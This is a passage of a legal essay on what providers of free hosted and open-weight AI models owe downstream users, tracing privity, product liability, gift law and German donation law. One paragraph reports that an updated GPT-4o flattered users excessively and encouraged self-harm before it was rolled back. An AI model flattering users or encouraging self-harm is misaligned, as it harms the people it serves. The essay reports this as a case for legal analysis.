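# Duties of providers of free and openly released AI models to the people who use them

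## Free and open models, and the people between maker and user

Many widely used artificial intelligence (AI) models are free to use. Some run behind chatbots that companies fund with advertising, user data or other customers' fees. Others are available for anyone to download from public websites, and many reach the public only after a second firm has changed them. Two bodies of law are relevant to suppliers' duties. Consumer-protection law sets out what a business must deliver to a private customer, and product-safety law covers goods that hurt people. Both developed largely around sales, but a free model has no price and its maker may never have dealt with the person it harms. It is therefore often unclear which duties apply, who owes them and to whom.

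### Hosted models and downloadable weights

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it has learned, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, divides a model into three parts: the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation; the parameters, which include the weights; and the code that runs the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. The larger version of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to its technical documentation (DeepSeek, 2026).

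Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from someone else's. They can change what it does by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, usually on a small set of data. A firm might fine-tune a general model on several thousand tax questions with good answers and get a passable tax assistant, but fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards.

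The provider is the person or company that develops a model and first makes it available to others. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send in questions through a chat page or an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, under whatever licence.

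A company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it at any time, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have deleted the files from its own page and offered better ones, but every existing copy would have kept working.

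*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, describes the same asymmetry. According to the framework, a host can roll out a repair to everyone, while a repair to open weights works only where downstream developers choose to install it. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

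This matters for the law because many familiar duties assume that the supplier keeps some control over what it supplies. A duty to send updates, fix a fault or recall a dangerous product is easy to apply to a hosted chatbot. Once people have downloaded a model, the publisher can still warn them and offer a replacement, but it often has no list of who they are. Downloading also benefits users, who can keep a version that works, whereas customers of a host must take whatever version it is running.

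### Why "open-weight" does not mean "open source"

"Open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source" for most downloadable models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, though people often use "open source" for all of them. The two terms differ in what the publisher releases and what the licence allows.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires a release to include the model's weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data. With the weights alone, an outsider can run the model but can learn little about how it was made. Few publishers provide all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires. Some releases are fuller, such as the Swiss *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which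 has its weights and code under the Apache 2.0 licence and was trained only on public datasets.

A free and open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute the software. The older definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour, so standard open-source licences cannot forbid particular uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about the acceptable-use rules that some publishers try to add.

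DeepSeek publishes the weights of DeepSeek V4 under the MIT License, a permissive software licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) explains that permissive licences let people use, modify and distribute the material freely, even inside proprietary products. DeepSeek also offers the model through its own API, under separate terms of service. Its documentation describes the training data only in general terms, as public internet material and licensed datasets. So although the licence is open source, the model is not open-source AI as the Open Source Initiative defines it. A legal rule that favours "open source" has to make clear whether it means the licence or the Initiative's definition.

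The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026 under a licence that opens much like the MIT text. It grants permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify and sell the model, but adds two conditions. A business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than 20 million US dollars over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) credited Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight" and not trying to call the licence open source.

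Moonshot's limits depend on the size and type of the business. Other licences restrict what a model can be used for. The licence for BLOOM, an earlier research model, belongs to a family of licences that prohibit uses such as surveillance and disinformation. Of the top 500 models that *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* examined, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences and 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable-use rules. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, come with a separate use policy. Both the MIT License and Moonshot's licence provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability for any consequences.

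### The chain from provider to user

Most providers of open weights upload them to a repository, a third-party website where people can download models. The largest, Hugging Face, held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing which models descend from which. The model may then go through an intermediary, a firm or person who adapts, hosts or builds on it and passes the result on. A downstream user is anyone who uses the model or something built on it, whether or not they ever dealt with the provider.

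*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the family trees of models on Hugging Face. One IBM base model, Granite 3.1, for example, had eighteen direct descendants. Five were fine-tuned versions, and thirteen were quantizations, copies that store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper machines.

Popular models have far more. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448, against 82,506 for Google's models, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives were appearing each day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports a higher figure from Alibaba, more than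 300,000 descendants of the 460 or so models it has opened. The figures seem to differ mostly because Alibaba's includes models outside Hugging Face. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives the larger figure as the overall total and the smaller one for Hugging Face alone.

These figures are a poor guide to how many people use any given derivative. About half the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Still, intermediaries clearly account for a good part of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models and 7% to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original.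 Developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. One of them, a community account called Unsloth that republishes models in compressed and ready-to-tune form, was the third-largest source of derivatives by August 2026, after Alibaba and Google.

Some intermediaries run the model without changing it. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a later release of DeepSeek V4 as a trial service, and says on its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page that it neither owns nor developed the model. A person who tries it is subject to NVIDIA's conditions for the trial, NVIDIA's agreement for the model, and the MIT License from DeepSeek. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3, seven hosts were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Customers of such hosts may use a model every day without dealing with its provider.

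A gated download gives a provider a slightly closer relationship with the people who download its model. The Apertus developers use one to record that each person has accepted their acceptable-use policy. But this covers only people who download the files from the source. Someone who uses an app built by one of those people has not accepted any terms from the Apertus developers. Casper and colleagues observe that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across borders, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable when something goes wrong.

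### Four sources of duty

One fault can lead to different kinds of legal claims. Suppose a translation app mistranslates the warning "do not cover" on an electric heater as "cover". The user drapes a towel over the heater, starting a fire that spreads to the neighbour's flat.

The user may have a contract with the company that runs the app. The company's contractual duties come from what the two sides agreed and, if the user is a consumer, from statutes that set minimum terms. As a rule only a party to the contract can enforce it, although in the EU consumer associations and public authorities can also take a business to court over its treatment of consumers in general. A user whose claim succeeds can demand a working service, reduce the price if they paid one, or end the contract, and can often claim damages. The neighbour has no contract to rely on.

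Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care where carelessness could foreseeably hurt somebody. Both the user and the neighbour can sue for it, whether or not they have an agreement with the company. They have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the damage. The failure to meet the duty can be hard to prove for an AI model, because the developer holds the evidence of what it tested and knew. Claimants who win get money for personal injury and damaged property, but courts in England and the United States are much less willing to compensate people who have only lost money.

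Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even without proof that the maker was careless. The neighbour can sue here too. A claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Compensation again covers injury and damage to other property, so a user who is disappointed with a bad translation gets nothing. Free models may fall outside the rule because it covers only products, a word that lawmakers chose with physical goods in mind. In the EU, the rule also requires commercial activity, meaning that the supply has a business character, which is possible even when nobody charges for the product.

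Under public safety regulation, a supplier owes its duty to the public at large, and a public authority enforces it. The rules may require the supplier to test a product, document it, warn of dangers or report accidents. An authority that finds a breach can order changes, take the product off the market or impose a fine, which goes to public funds. The neighbour with the burnt flat can complain but usually gets no money from the authority, although an official finding of a breach may help in a private lawsuit. An order to stop offering a hosted model can take effect within hours. But if thousands of people have already copied a model's weights, an order against the publisher removes the publisher's page but does not affect those copies.

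### Four test cases

Whether any of these duties applies to a free model depends on how the model reached the user and what its provider gained. Four hypothetical cases vary those facts.

With *the free chatbot*, a consumer opens an account and pays nothing, while the company trains on the chats and shows advertisements. The consumer deals directly with the company, which controls the model throughout. It is unclear whether someone who provides data and attention instead of money has the rights of a paying customer.

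In *The released model*, a company publishes a model's weights free under an open-source licence and sells hosted access to the same model, much as DeepSeek does with V4. A person who downloads the weights has paid nothing and may never become a customer. Does selling hosted access make the free copy a commercial product, with the duties that follow?

In *The adapted app*, a small firm fine-tunes the released model into a free health app, and a user is harmed by following the app's dosage advice. If the user knows of either company, it is probably the small firm. The larger company that released the model made most of what is inside the app but had no say in its purpose. The fault might lie in the original weights, the fine-tuning or an interaction of the two. The question is which company is accountable to the user, and whether both might be.

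The last case is *the university model*, in which a research group publishes weights and earns nothing from them, with no advertisements, user data or paid version. If legal duties depend on commercial activity, the group may owe very little, which leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible to a person the model harms.

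## Privity: how makers came to owe duties to people they never dealt with

Privity is the direct contractual link between two parties. Someone who buys a kettle is in privity with the shop but usually not with the factory, and a guest who uses the kettle is in privity with neither. In the nineteenth century, English judges and some American ones would not let an injured person sue the supplier of a faulty thing without such a link. Under that rule, the user of the adapted health app might have had a claim against the small firm behind the app, but not against the company that released the model inside it.

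Courts abandoned the privity rule for physical injuries in two stages. They first let people who had no contract with a maker sue it for negligence. Decades later, American courts also held manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. The rule survives elsewhere, for example in EU consumers' claims that digital content does not conform to the contract.

### The mail coach and the mislabelled poison

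The English Court of Exchequer gave the rule its best-known statement in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). Wright had a paid contract with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in safe repair. Other contractors, who had agreed to provide the coach's horses and drivers, hired Winterbottom. In August 1840 the coach, which had hidden defects, broke down while he was driving it. He fell, was lamed for life, and sued Wright.

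All four judges found for Wright. Lord Abinger, who presided, feared that if the driver could sue, every passenger and passer-by could too, with "absurd and outrageous consequences" without limit. He also thought it unjust to reopen a contract after the supplier had satisfied his customer and the two had settled their accounts. Baron Alderson wanted to confine claims to the contracting parties, because a court that went one step further would have no reason not to go fifty. Baron Rolfe reasoned more narrowly that Wright's duty to repair the coach came only from his contract, so he owed it to the Postmaster-General and not to the driver. Rolfe accepted that this was hard on Winterbottom.

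Winterbottom's lawyer had given the example of a contractor who supplies the government with badly made muskets, one of which bursts in a soldier's hands. The contractor knew that some soldier would fire it, even if he could not know which one. None of the judges responded to this example, but later courts relied on much the same idea of a foreseeable user.

Ten years later, in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, allowed a claim without privity, in an opinion by Chief Judge Ruggles. Mary Ann Thomas's doctor had prescribed extract of dandelion, a mild remedy. The local druggist sold her family the contents of a jar labelled as dandelion, but it held belladonna, a deadly poison, and she nearly died. The business of Winchester, a dealer in New York City, had mislabelled the jar. He had sold it to another druggist, who sold it to the local one. A jury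 awarded $800, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, and Winchester appealed.

Ruggles reasoned that selling belladonna under a false label would almost inevitably kill or seriously injure someone. The victim was also unlikely to be Winchester's own customer, a dealer who would not take the medicine. Winchester's duty therefore came from the nature of his business and the danger to others, and the contract of sale did not limit it.

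But Ruggles kept the older rule for ordinary goods. If A carelessly builds a wagon and sells it to B, a stranger who is riding in it when it overturns cannot sue A. Ruggles thought careless wagon-building did not put human life in imminent danger. That was hard to defend, since overturning wagons also kill people. Later New York judges extended makers' liability, allowing claims by workmen who fell from a badly built scaffold and by someone injured when a restaurant's coffee urn exploded.

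### Buick's wheel and Stevenson's ginger beer

The same court replaced this list of dangerous things with a general test in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, in an opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916). Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. One wheel had spokes of defective wood, and it collapsed and threw MacPherson out. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable firm that had supplied it with eighty thousand others. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect, and Buick had not made one. Nobody alleged that Buick knew about the defect, so the claim rested on negligence, not fraud.

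Cardozo held that a manufacturer has a duty of care, regardless of contract, if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. The danger must be probable, not merely possible, because almost anything can hurt somebody if it is defective. Cars plainly qualified. Cardozo observed that Buick admitted a duty to protect only the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car.

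The facts favored MacPherson less than the opinion suggests. Peter Strauss, a Columbia law professor, told Hond (2020), in *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law*, that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought the decision unfair to Buick on the facts alone. The supplier's paint had hidden the bad wood in the wheel, and MacPherson had spent a year hauling heavy stones in the car. Llewellyn still approved of the decision as a response to an economy in which distant factories made goods for a mass market.

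The House of Lords took a similar step in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). In August 1928 May Donoghue went to a café in Paisley with a friend, who ordered her ice cream and an opaque bottle of ginger beer. Donoghue had already drunk some when her friend poured out the rest and, she alleged, a decomposing snail floated out. She had no contract with the café, because her friend had bought the drink, and none with Stevenson, the manufacturer. She sued Stevenson for £500.

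The judges held, by three votes to two, that Donoghue had a case in law. A manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of care if it sends out a product meant to arrive as it left the factory, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine it on the way, and knows that carelessness could cause injury. Lord Atkin, in the majority, based this on the wider principle that people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone they can foresee their conduct will closely affect. The court assumed for the sake of argument that Donoghue's story was true. Nobody ever proved that there was a snail, because Stevenson died soon afterwards and his executors settled the claim, according to the Insurance Institute of London.

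The majority also had to deal with *Winterbottom*, the mail coach case. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, thought it meant that no manufacturer was liable to a stranger for negligent construction. Lord Atkin replied that the driver had pleaded only a breach of Wright's contract and had alleged no separate negligence. On this reading, the case never decided whether a careless manufacturer owes a duty to strangers. Cardozo had already noted that Wright had not manufactured the coach.

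### How firm the rule had been

American lawyers long told this history as a heroic story. William Prosser, the leading American scholar of injury law in the mid-twentieth century, described privity as a "citadel" and Cardozo as bursting over its ramparts with an axe. In this version, manufacturers were largely safe from consumers' claims until 1916.

In *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* (2023), Alexandra Lahav argues that the citadel of privity never existed for mass-market goods. Lahav searched American state court decisions from before 1916 and found 110 that mention *Winterbottom*, against 194 that cite *Thomas*. Only 25 of the 110 concern products. In twelve of those, the injury happened outside work, and courts rejected privity in seven, including every case about mass-produced goods. The cases that applied privity mostly involved buildings or specially installed machinery.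 Workers brought the other thirteen claims, of which courts let seven proceed and dismissed six for lack of privity.

Many of these judges said a manufacturer owed a "public duty" to everyone who might use its goods. In 1908, for instance, New Jersey's highest court let Sara Tomlinson sue the meat company Armour over a can of ham that had poisoned her, though she had bought it from a grocer. The judges noted that neither the grocer nor the customer could test the contents of a sealed can without eating them.

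The count is good evidence about consumer goods, but it does not show that lawyers imagined the rule. Ruggles plainly endorsed it for wagons in the case that Lahav would make central to the history. In 1903 a federal appeals court called privity the established rule before finding an exception for a farm worker whose leg a threshing machine had crushed. Lahav's main sample also misses decisions that applied privity without naming *Winterbottom*, such as an 1873 New York ruling about an exploding boiler. The figures do show that many judges treated the supposed exceptions as the ordinary rule well before Cardozo.

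Privity also survived *MacPherson* in New York, the state that had supposedly abolished it. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) traces how the case was applied in New York's Appellate Division, the courts directly below the state's Court of Appeals. For thirty years, Appellate Division judges often hindered the new rule as much as they helped it, while courts in many other states, the federal system and other common-law countries accepted it faster. Their mistakes were hard to correct because a losing party could appeal a question of law to the Court of Appeals without permission only if the Appellate Division had reversed the trial court or its own judges had disagreed. Otherwise, Van Detta explains, an injured person might need permission to appeal, which was difficult to get.

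Van Detta's account is compatible with Lahav's, because Lahav counted cases across the country up to 1916 and Van Detta mainly studied what one state's courts did next. Van Detta's account also suggests that if a top court rules that the provider of a free AI model owes a duty to strangers, lower courts may take decades to settle which other providers the ruling covers.

### Liability without carelessness

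*MacPherson* and *Donoghue* helped only people who could prove negligence. Lahav recounts a 1909 Wisconsin case in which a needle in a bar of soap entered a man's palm and disabled him. He had bought the soap from a shop, but the court accepted that its manufacturer, Armour again, owed him a duty. He still lost, because the judges thought the accident was too unlikely to require Armour to guard against it. He would probably have won under strict liability, since soap with a needle in it is defective however careful the factory was.

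Contract law already held sellers strictly liable. When a business sells goods, the law adds an unwritten promise, called the implied warranty of merchantability, that they are fit for ordinary use. A seller that delivers unfit goods breaks this promise, even if it took every care. But privity still kept people from enforcing the promise against a maker they had never dealt with.

In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (Francis, 1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court removed this obstacle for cars. Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth from a dealer for his wife, Helen, and he alone signed the contract. Ten days after delivery, she was driving at about 20 miles an hour when she heard a crack. The steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall. The crash damaged the front of the car so badly that nobody could tell which part had failed, so the trial judge dismissed her negligence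 claims, leaving only the warranty claims.

The Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict against both the dealer and Chrysler, the manufacturer. According to Odgers's summary in *Sales*, the warranty ran from both of them to the buyer, his family and anyone else using the car with his consent. The court also refused to enforce a printed clause disclaiming the warranty. It would have been odd to let manufacturers avoid liability by selling through independent dealers. Francis had noted that they stopped contracting directly with the public partly to escape warranty claims, while advertising to the public themselves.

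The California Supreme Court moved strict liability out of contract law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. About two years later, a piece of wood he was turning on it flew out and struck his forehead. Experts testified that the screws holding parts of the machine together were inadequate. Yuba, the manufacturer, objected that Greenman had waited too long to give the notice of breach of warranty that sales law required.

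Justice Roger Traynor replied that the notice rule suited dealings between merchants and should not bar an injured consumer's claim. A manufacturer that puts a product on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. The liability comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so it does not depend on a warranty or a contract. Traynor wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries from their defective products, because the injured people were powerless to protect themselves.

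The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, turned this into a general rule in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), with Prosser as the main drafter. A Restatement is not legislation, but most American states adopted the rule in some form. It makes a seller liable for physical harm from a product in a defective condition that makes it unreasonably dangerous, provided that the seller is "engaged in the business of selling such a product" and the product reaches the user without substantial change. The seller is liable even if it was careful and even if the user bought nothing. The Institute's commentary includes people who receive a product as a gift among the users protected, and it excludes occasional sellers, such as a person who sells a neighbour a jar of jam.

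### What carries over to a free model

Courts have long allowed claims by injured people who had not paid for the product. Donoghue drank what her friend had bought, and Helen Henningsen and William Greenman were using gifts. Even before *Winterbottom*, an English court let a son recover for injuries from a gun his father had bought for him, though it relied on the seller's fraud. The company that released the model used in the adapted app could not defeat a claim simply by showing that the user had paid nothing and had never dealt with the company. Privity is hardly a problem for the free chatbot, because the user opens an account with the company that provides it.

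The analogy to AI models is weaker in other respects. These cases concerned physical things, and Lahav found that courts before 1916 usually did apply privity to services, so a third party could rarely sue over a botched title search or a telegram that went astray. Downloadable model weights look more like a product than a hosted model does, but neither closely resembles a physical product such as a car wheel.

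In the adapted app, the model also reaches the user through a firm that has changed it. The small firm is in roughly the position of Buick, which put the finished car on the market, and the company that released the model is in the position of the wheel maker. Cardozo held that Buick could not excuse itself by pointing to its supplier's good reputation. By the same reasoning, a firm that builds a health app should check the dosage advice even if a famous company trained the model. Cardozo left open whether the wheel maker would also have been liable. He thought its negligence might be too remote from the injury, because Buick also had to fail in its duty to inspect for the injury to occur. In Section 402A, the Institute likewise took no position on sellers of components or of products that they expect others to change substantially.

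The comparison is imperfect here as well, in a way that favours the user. Cardozo required only "ordinary and simple tests" of Buick, and such tests could have exposed a rotten spoke. A model can produce sound dosage advice in a thousand trials and dangerous advice when the next person words the question differently. The firm adapting it may have no simple test that would find the fault, which weakens the argument for holding only that firm responsible.

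Foreseeability matters more for the university model. Cardozo borrowed much of his reasoning from an English judge, Lord Esher, who would have imposed no duty where chance determined who would use the goods, or whether anyone would. A research group that posts weights for other specialists might argue that any use by consumers was a matter of chance, but a company that promotes its weights as a base for commercial apps could not.

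A larger gap in the analogy is that every supplier in these cases had taken money from somebody. Wright hired out his coach, and Winchester, Buick, Stevenson, Chrysler and Yuba all sold their goods. Even when the injured person had not paid, someone earlier in the chain had. Nobody pays for the university model at any point, and nobody pays for the copy of the released model that a person downloads. A rule that the victim needs no contract with the maker does not by itself establish that the maker can owe a duty without selling anything.

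The gap is serious for strict liability, because the American rule grew out of sales law and section 402A, by its wording, applies to those in the business of selling. The university group is not in that business. The company behind the released model sells hosted access, so a claimant could at least argue that it is, but would have to persuade a court that the free copy counts as part of the same business.

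Several remarks by judges in negligence cases suggest a duty that does not depend on a sale. Ruggles wrote that Winchester would have been just as liable if he had given the belladonna to the druggist "without price". Cardozo said that a manufacturer who sells to a dealer invites the dealer's customers to use the product. Someone who publishes weights for anyone to download invites people to use them even more directly. If Lahav is right that earlier judges saw a public duty in these cases, the duty need not have come from the sale, which was the usual way of creating the danger.

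Remarks of this kind do not bind later courts, because nobody in those cases had given anything away. Lord Atkin's statement of the rule, which LawGovPol's *Case study* quotes, refers to a manufacturer of products "which he sells". Buckmaster, in dissent, said that a duty independent of contract would be the same whether the maker had sold the article or given it away, as part of his argument that neither kind of maker owed the consumer anything. The majority held that sellers do owe a duty. If Buckmaster was right to treat the two alike, a maker who gives a product away must take care as well.

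## What a giver owes for something given away

Supply is gratuitous when the supplier receives nothing in return. A neighbour who gives away an old ladder makes a private gift. He has no business interest in the gift and probably did not make the ladder. A company that hands out sachets of shampoo makes a promotional gift, which should bring it sales. In a public release, someone makes a thing available for anyone to take, as a publisher of model weights does. The publisher may be a business or a volunteer, and often does not know who takes the thing released.

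American property law recognises a gift when the donor intends to give the thing and delivers it, and the recipient accepts it, according to Open Casebook's *Gifts*. Published weights fit this description loosely, because the publisher keeps its own copy and the person who downloads another gets a licence to use it. This is closer to a free loan or to permission to walk across a field. Courts have often reasoned about loans and permissions as they did about gifts, so the old cases on all three are relevant.

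### Dangers the giver knew about

The best-known English statement of the older rule comes from a case about land, *Gautret v Egerton* (1867). The owners let people cross their canal bridges to reach some docks. Leon Gautret fell into a cutting and died, and the claim over his death alleged that the owners had negligently left the place unsafe. The Court of Common Pleas dismissed the claim because it did not allege a hidden danger that the owners knew about and failed to disclose.

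Justice Willes compared the permission to a gift. He thought a giver is responsible for damage from a faulty thing only if the giver knew of the fault and failed to warn the recipient, and only if that failure amounted to something like fraud. He also gave the example closest to a public release in the old cases: if a landowner dedicates a road full of ruts to the public, the public must take it as it is, though the owner may be liable if he then digs a pit in it.

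American courts applied the same rule to loans. In *Gagnon v. Dana*, decided by the New Hampshire Supreme Court in 1897, the defendants had lent brackets free of charge for work on a building, and one of the borrower's workmen was hurt. The court held that the lenders had to disclose only the dangerous defects they knew of, even if they ought to have known of others. It wrote that holding a free lender liable for unknown defects would be "the grossest injustice", especially as the workman could apparently have found this one as easily as the lenders.

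The rule survives in some statutes. In California, a lender must compensate the borrower for damage caused by defects that the lender knew of and concealed (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, in force in January 2026). Louisiana is stricter about loans for consumption, in which the borrower uses the thing up and returns an equivalent. There, the lender is liable if he "knew or should have known" of the defect and did not mention it (Louisiana Legislature, *Lender's liability for damage caused by defects in the thing*, 2004).

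The difference between the two tests could decide a case about a free model. Suppose a research group finds that its model recommends ten times the safe dose of a children's medicine and publishes the weights without mentioning it. Both tests would count against the group. If the group never checked the model's answers about medicines, only the Louisiana test could count against it. A rule that depends on actual knowledge therefore gives a donor some reason not to look for dangers.

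The comparison with land is also much weaker in England than it once was. Since the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, occupiers have owed reasonable care both to visitors who merely have permission to enter and to those who come on business.

### Anyone who supplies a dangerous thing

Section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies to anyone who supplies a chattel (a movable thing) for another person to use. The American Law Institute's commentary expressly includes donors and lenders along with sellers. The supplier is liable for physical harm if it knows or has reason to know that the thing is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, has no reason to think that the users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to tell them.

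"Reason to know" is narrower than "should have known". A supplier has reason to know of a danger if it already has information from which a sensible person would infer the danger, and it does not have to look for more. Section 388 goes somewhat beyond *Gagnon*, because a lender who has seen the cracks in a bracket cannot defend himself by saying he did not infer the danger. The section also protects people other than the recipient if the supplier should expect them to use the thing or be endangered by it.

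In *Joyce Lloyd v. Lloyd*, a 1972 Kentucky case, the appeal court applied section 388 outside business because the injuries came from a dangerous thing that one private person had furnished for another to use. The lawyers and the trial judge had argued about what a landowner owes to people on the property, which the appeal court thought was irrelevant.

Makers owe more than this, because section 395 restates the duty of care from the Buick case. It refers to the purpose for which the thing "is supplied" and does not mention a sale. This somewhat supports the view that a maker who gives its product away must still take care, though nearly all the cases behind the section involved sales.

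With AI models, it is unclear whether a downloaded file is a chattel and what counts as telling users about a danger. Everyone who publishes a language model knows that it will sometimes give false answers, but most users now know this too, so a publisher may not have to warn them. That reasoning does not cover the overdose error, which users have no way to guess. Some American courts also excuse a supplier that reasonably relied on an expert customer to know the danger or pass the warning on. A publisher could make that argument more easily about a software firm that downloads its weights than about a teenager who does.

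### German donation law

The German Civil Code limits a donor's liability. Under section 521, a donor is liable only for acting intentionally or with gross negligence, meaning ignoring precautions that should have been obvious to anybody. Under section 522, the donor owes no interest for handing the gift over late. Section 523 covers gifts that somebody else has rights over, and section 524 covers faulty gifts. In both cases, the donor generally has to pay for the resulting damage only if the donor fraudulently concealed the problem.

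In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a company had given a farmer potato pulp left over from its production to feed to his bulls, and the animals fell ill. The court held that the lighter standard in section 521 also covers a failure to warn about the gift itself. The standard applies to tort claims on the same facts too, so a recipient cannot avoid it by suing only in tort.

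German lawyers disagree about whether someone who offers open-source software is a donor in this sense. Those who think so argue that the user gets a lasting right to use the program and pays nothing, and that both sides know this. But the Code defines a donation as enriching another person out of one's own assets, and a programmer who licenses a copy still has the program. Those who favour donation law answer that the programmer has given up a saleable right.

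Some licences require anyone who passes on a modified version to publish its source code. This requirement is probably better seen as a limit on what the licence permits than as a kind of payment, since a person who only runs the program owes nothing.

If the licence is closer to a free loan than a gift, the provider has the same protection, because section 599 also limits a lender's liability to intent and gross negligence. This protection applies between giver and recipient. It is less clear, and more important, whether it also applies to claims by a stranger hurt by an app built on the model. If it does not, the stranger would be better placed than the recipient, because the stranger would only have to show ordinary negligence.

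Under German law, a gift does not usually become an exchange just because the giver hopes for later business, so a company that publishes weights to advertise a paid service may still be a donor. Since 2022, however, section 516a has removed the protection of sections 523 and 524 from a business that gives a digital product to a consumer who provides personal data in return. Data that the business needs only to deliver the product or comply with the law does not count. Where the protection is removed, the rules for consumer contracts on digital products apply instead.

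### Free samples and strict liability

American courts extended strict liability to free goods when they were given away as advertising. In February 1965, a salesman gave Ellen McKisson, who owned a beauty shop in Amarillo, Texas, a sample of Zotos Lanolin Bath, a lotion for permanent waves. In April, one of her employees used it on her. The hair on the crown of her head fell out, and by morning her eyes were swollen shut. A chemical engineer testified that the lotion had probably separated in the container, leaving one part with enough acid to remove hair. The label did not tell users to shake it.

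Her husband sued the distributor. The jury found the lotion unfit for its purpose and set damages at $1,000, but it also found that using the lotion on bleached hair had been negligent. The appeal judges ruled for the distributor because they would not extend strict liability beyond food to a maker or distributor with no contract with the user, and because they thought her side's negligence defeated the rest of the claim.

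The Supreme Court of Texas, in *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates, Inc* (1967), restored the award. It said that a business that hands over an advertising sample, expecting to profit from future sales, "is in the same position as one who sells the product". The negligence over the bleached hair would have barred a claim based on the distributor's carelessness, but it was no defence to strict liability, so the choice of legal theory decided the case. Six weeks later, in *OM Franklin Serum Co. v. CA Hoover & Son* (1967), the same court summarised *McKisson* as a ruling about "sellers" of defective products, without mentioning that the lotion had been free.

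The American Law Institute generalised the idea in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which it approved in May 1997 (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, *Restatement Third, Torts*, 1997). Section 1 (reproduced by Open Casebook) covers anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". Under Section 20, a business "otherwise distributes" a product when it provides it in a commercial transaction other than a sale. Its examples include firms that provide products to promote their use "or some other commercial activity".

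That wording is broader than the Texas ruling because it does not require the business to hope to sell more of the same thing. It would cover a toaster that a bank gives each new customer, but not a neighbour's ladder or a cake baked for a school fair, because those involve no commercial transaction.

A published file raises a further problem, since the person who downloads it may have to make the dangerous object. Mannion (2020) asks whether Defense Distributed, the organisation behind the 3D-printable Liberator pistol, could be liable under the *Restatement (Third)* to someone injured by a defect. If the gun bursts because its owner printed it badly, the fault looks like the owner's, but if the design is too weak, even a carefully printed gun will have the flaw. Model weights are closer to a finished product, as users need only run them, but the same distinction will matter when somebody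 has fine-tuned them badly.

### Food donors and hospitals

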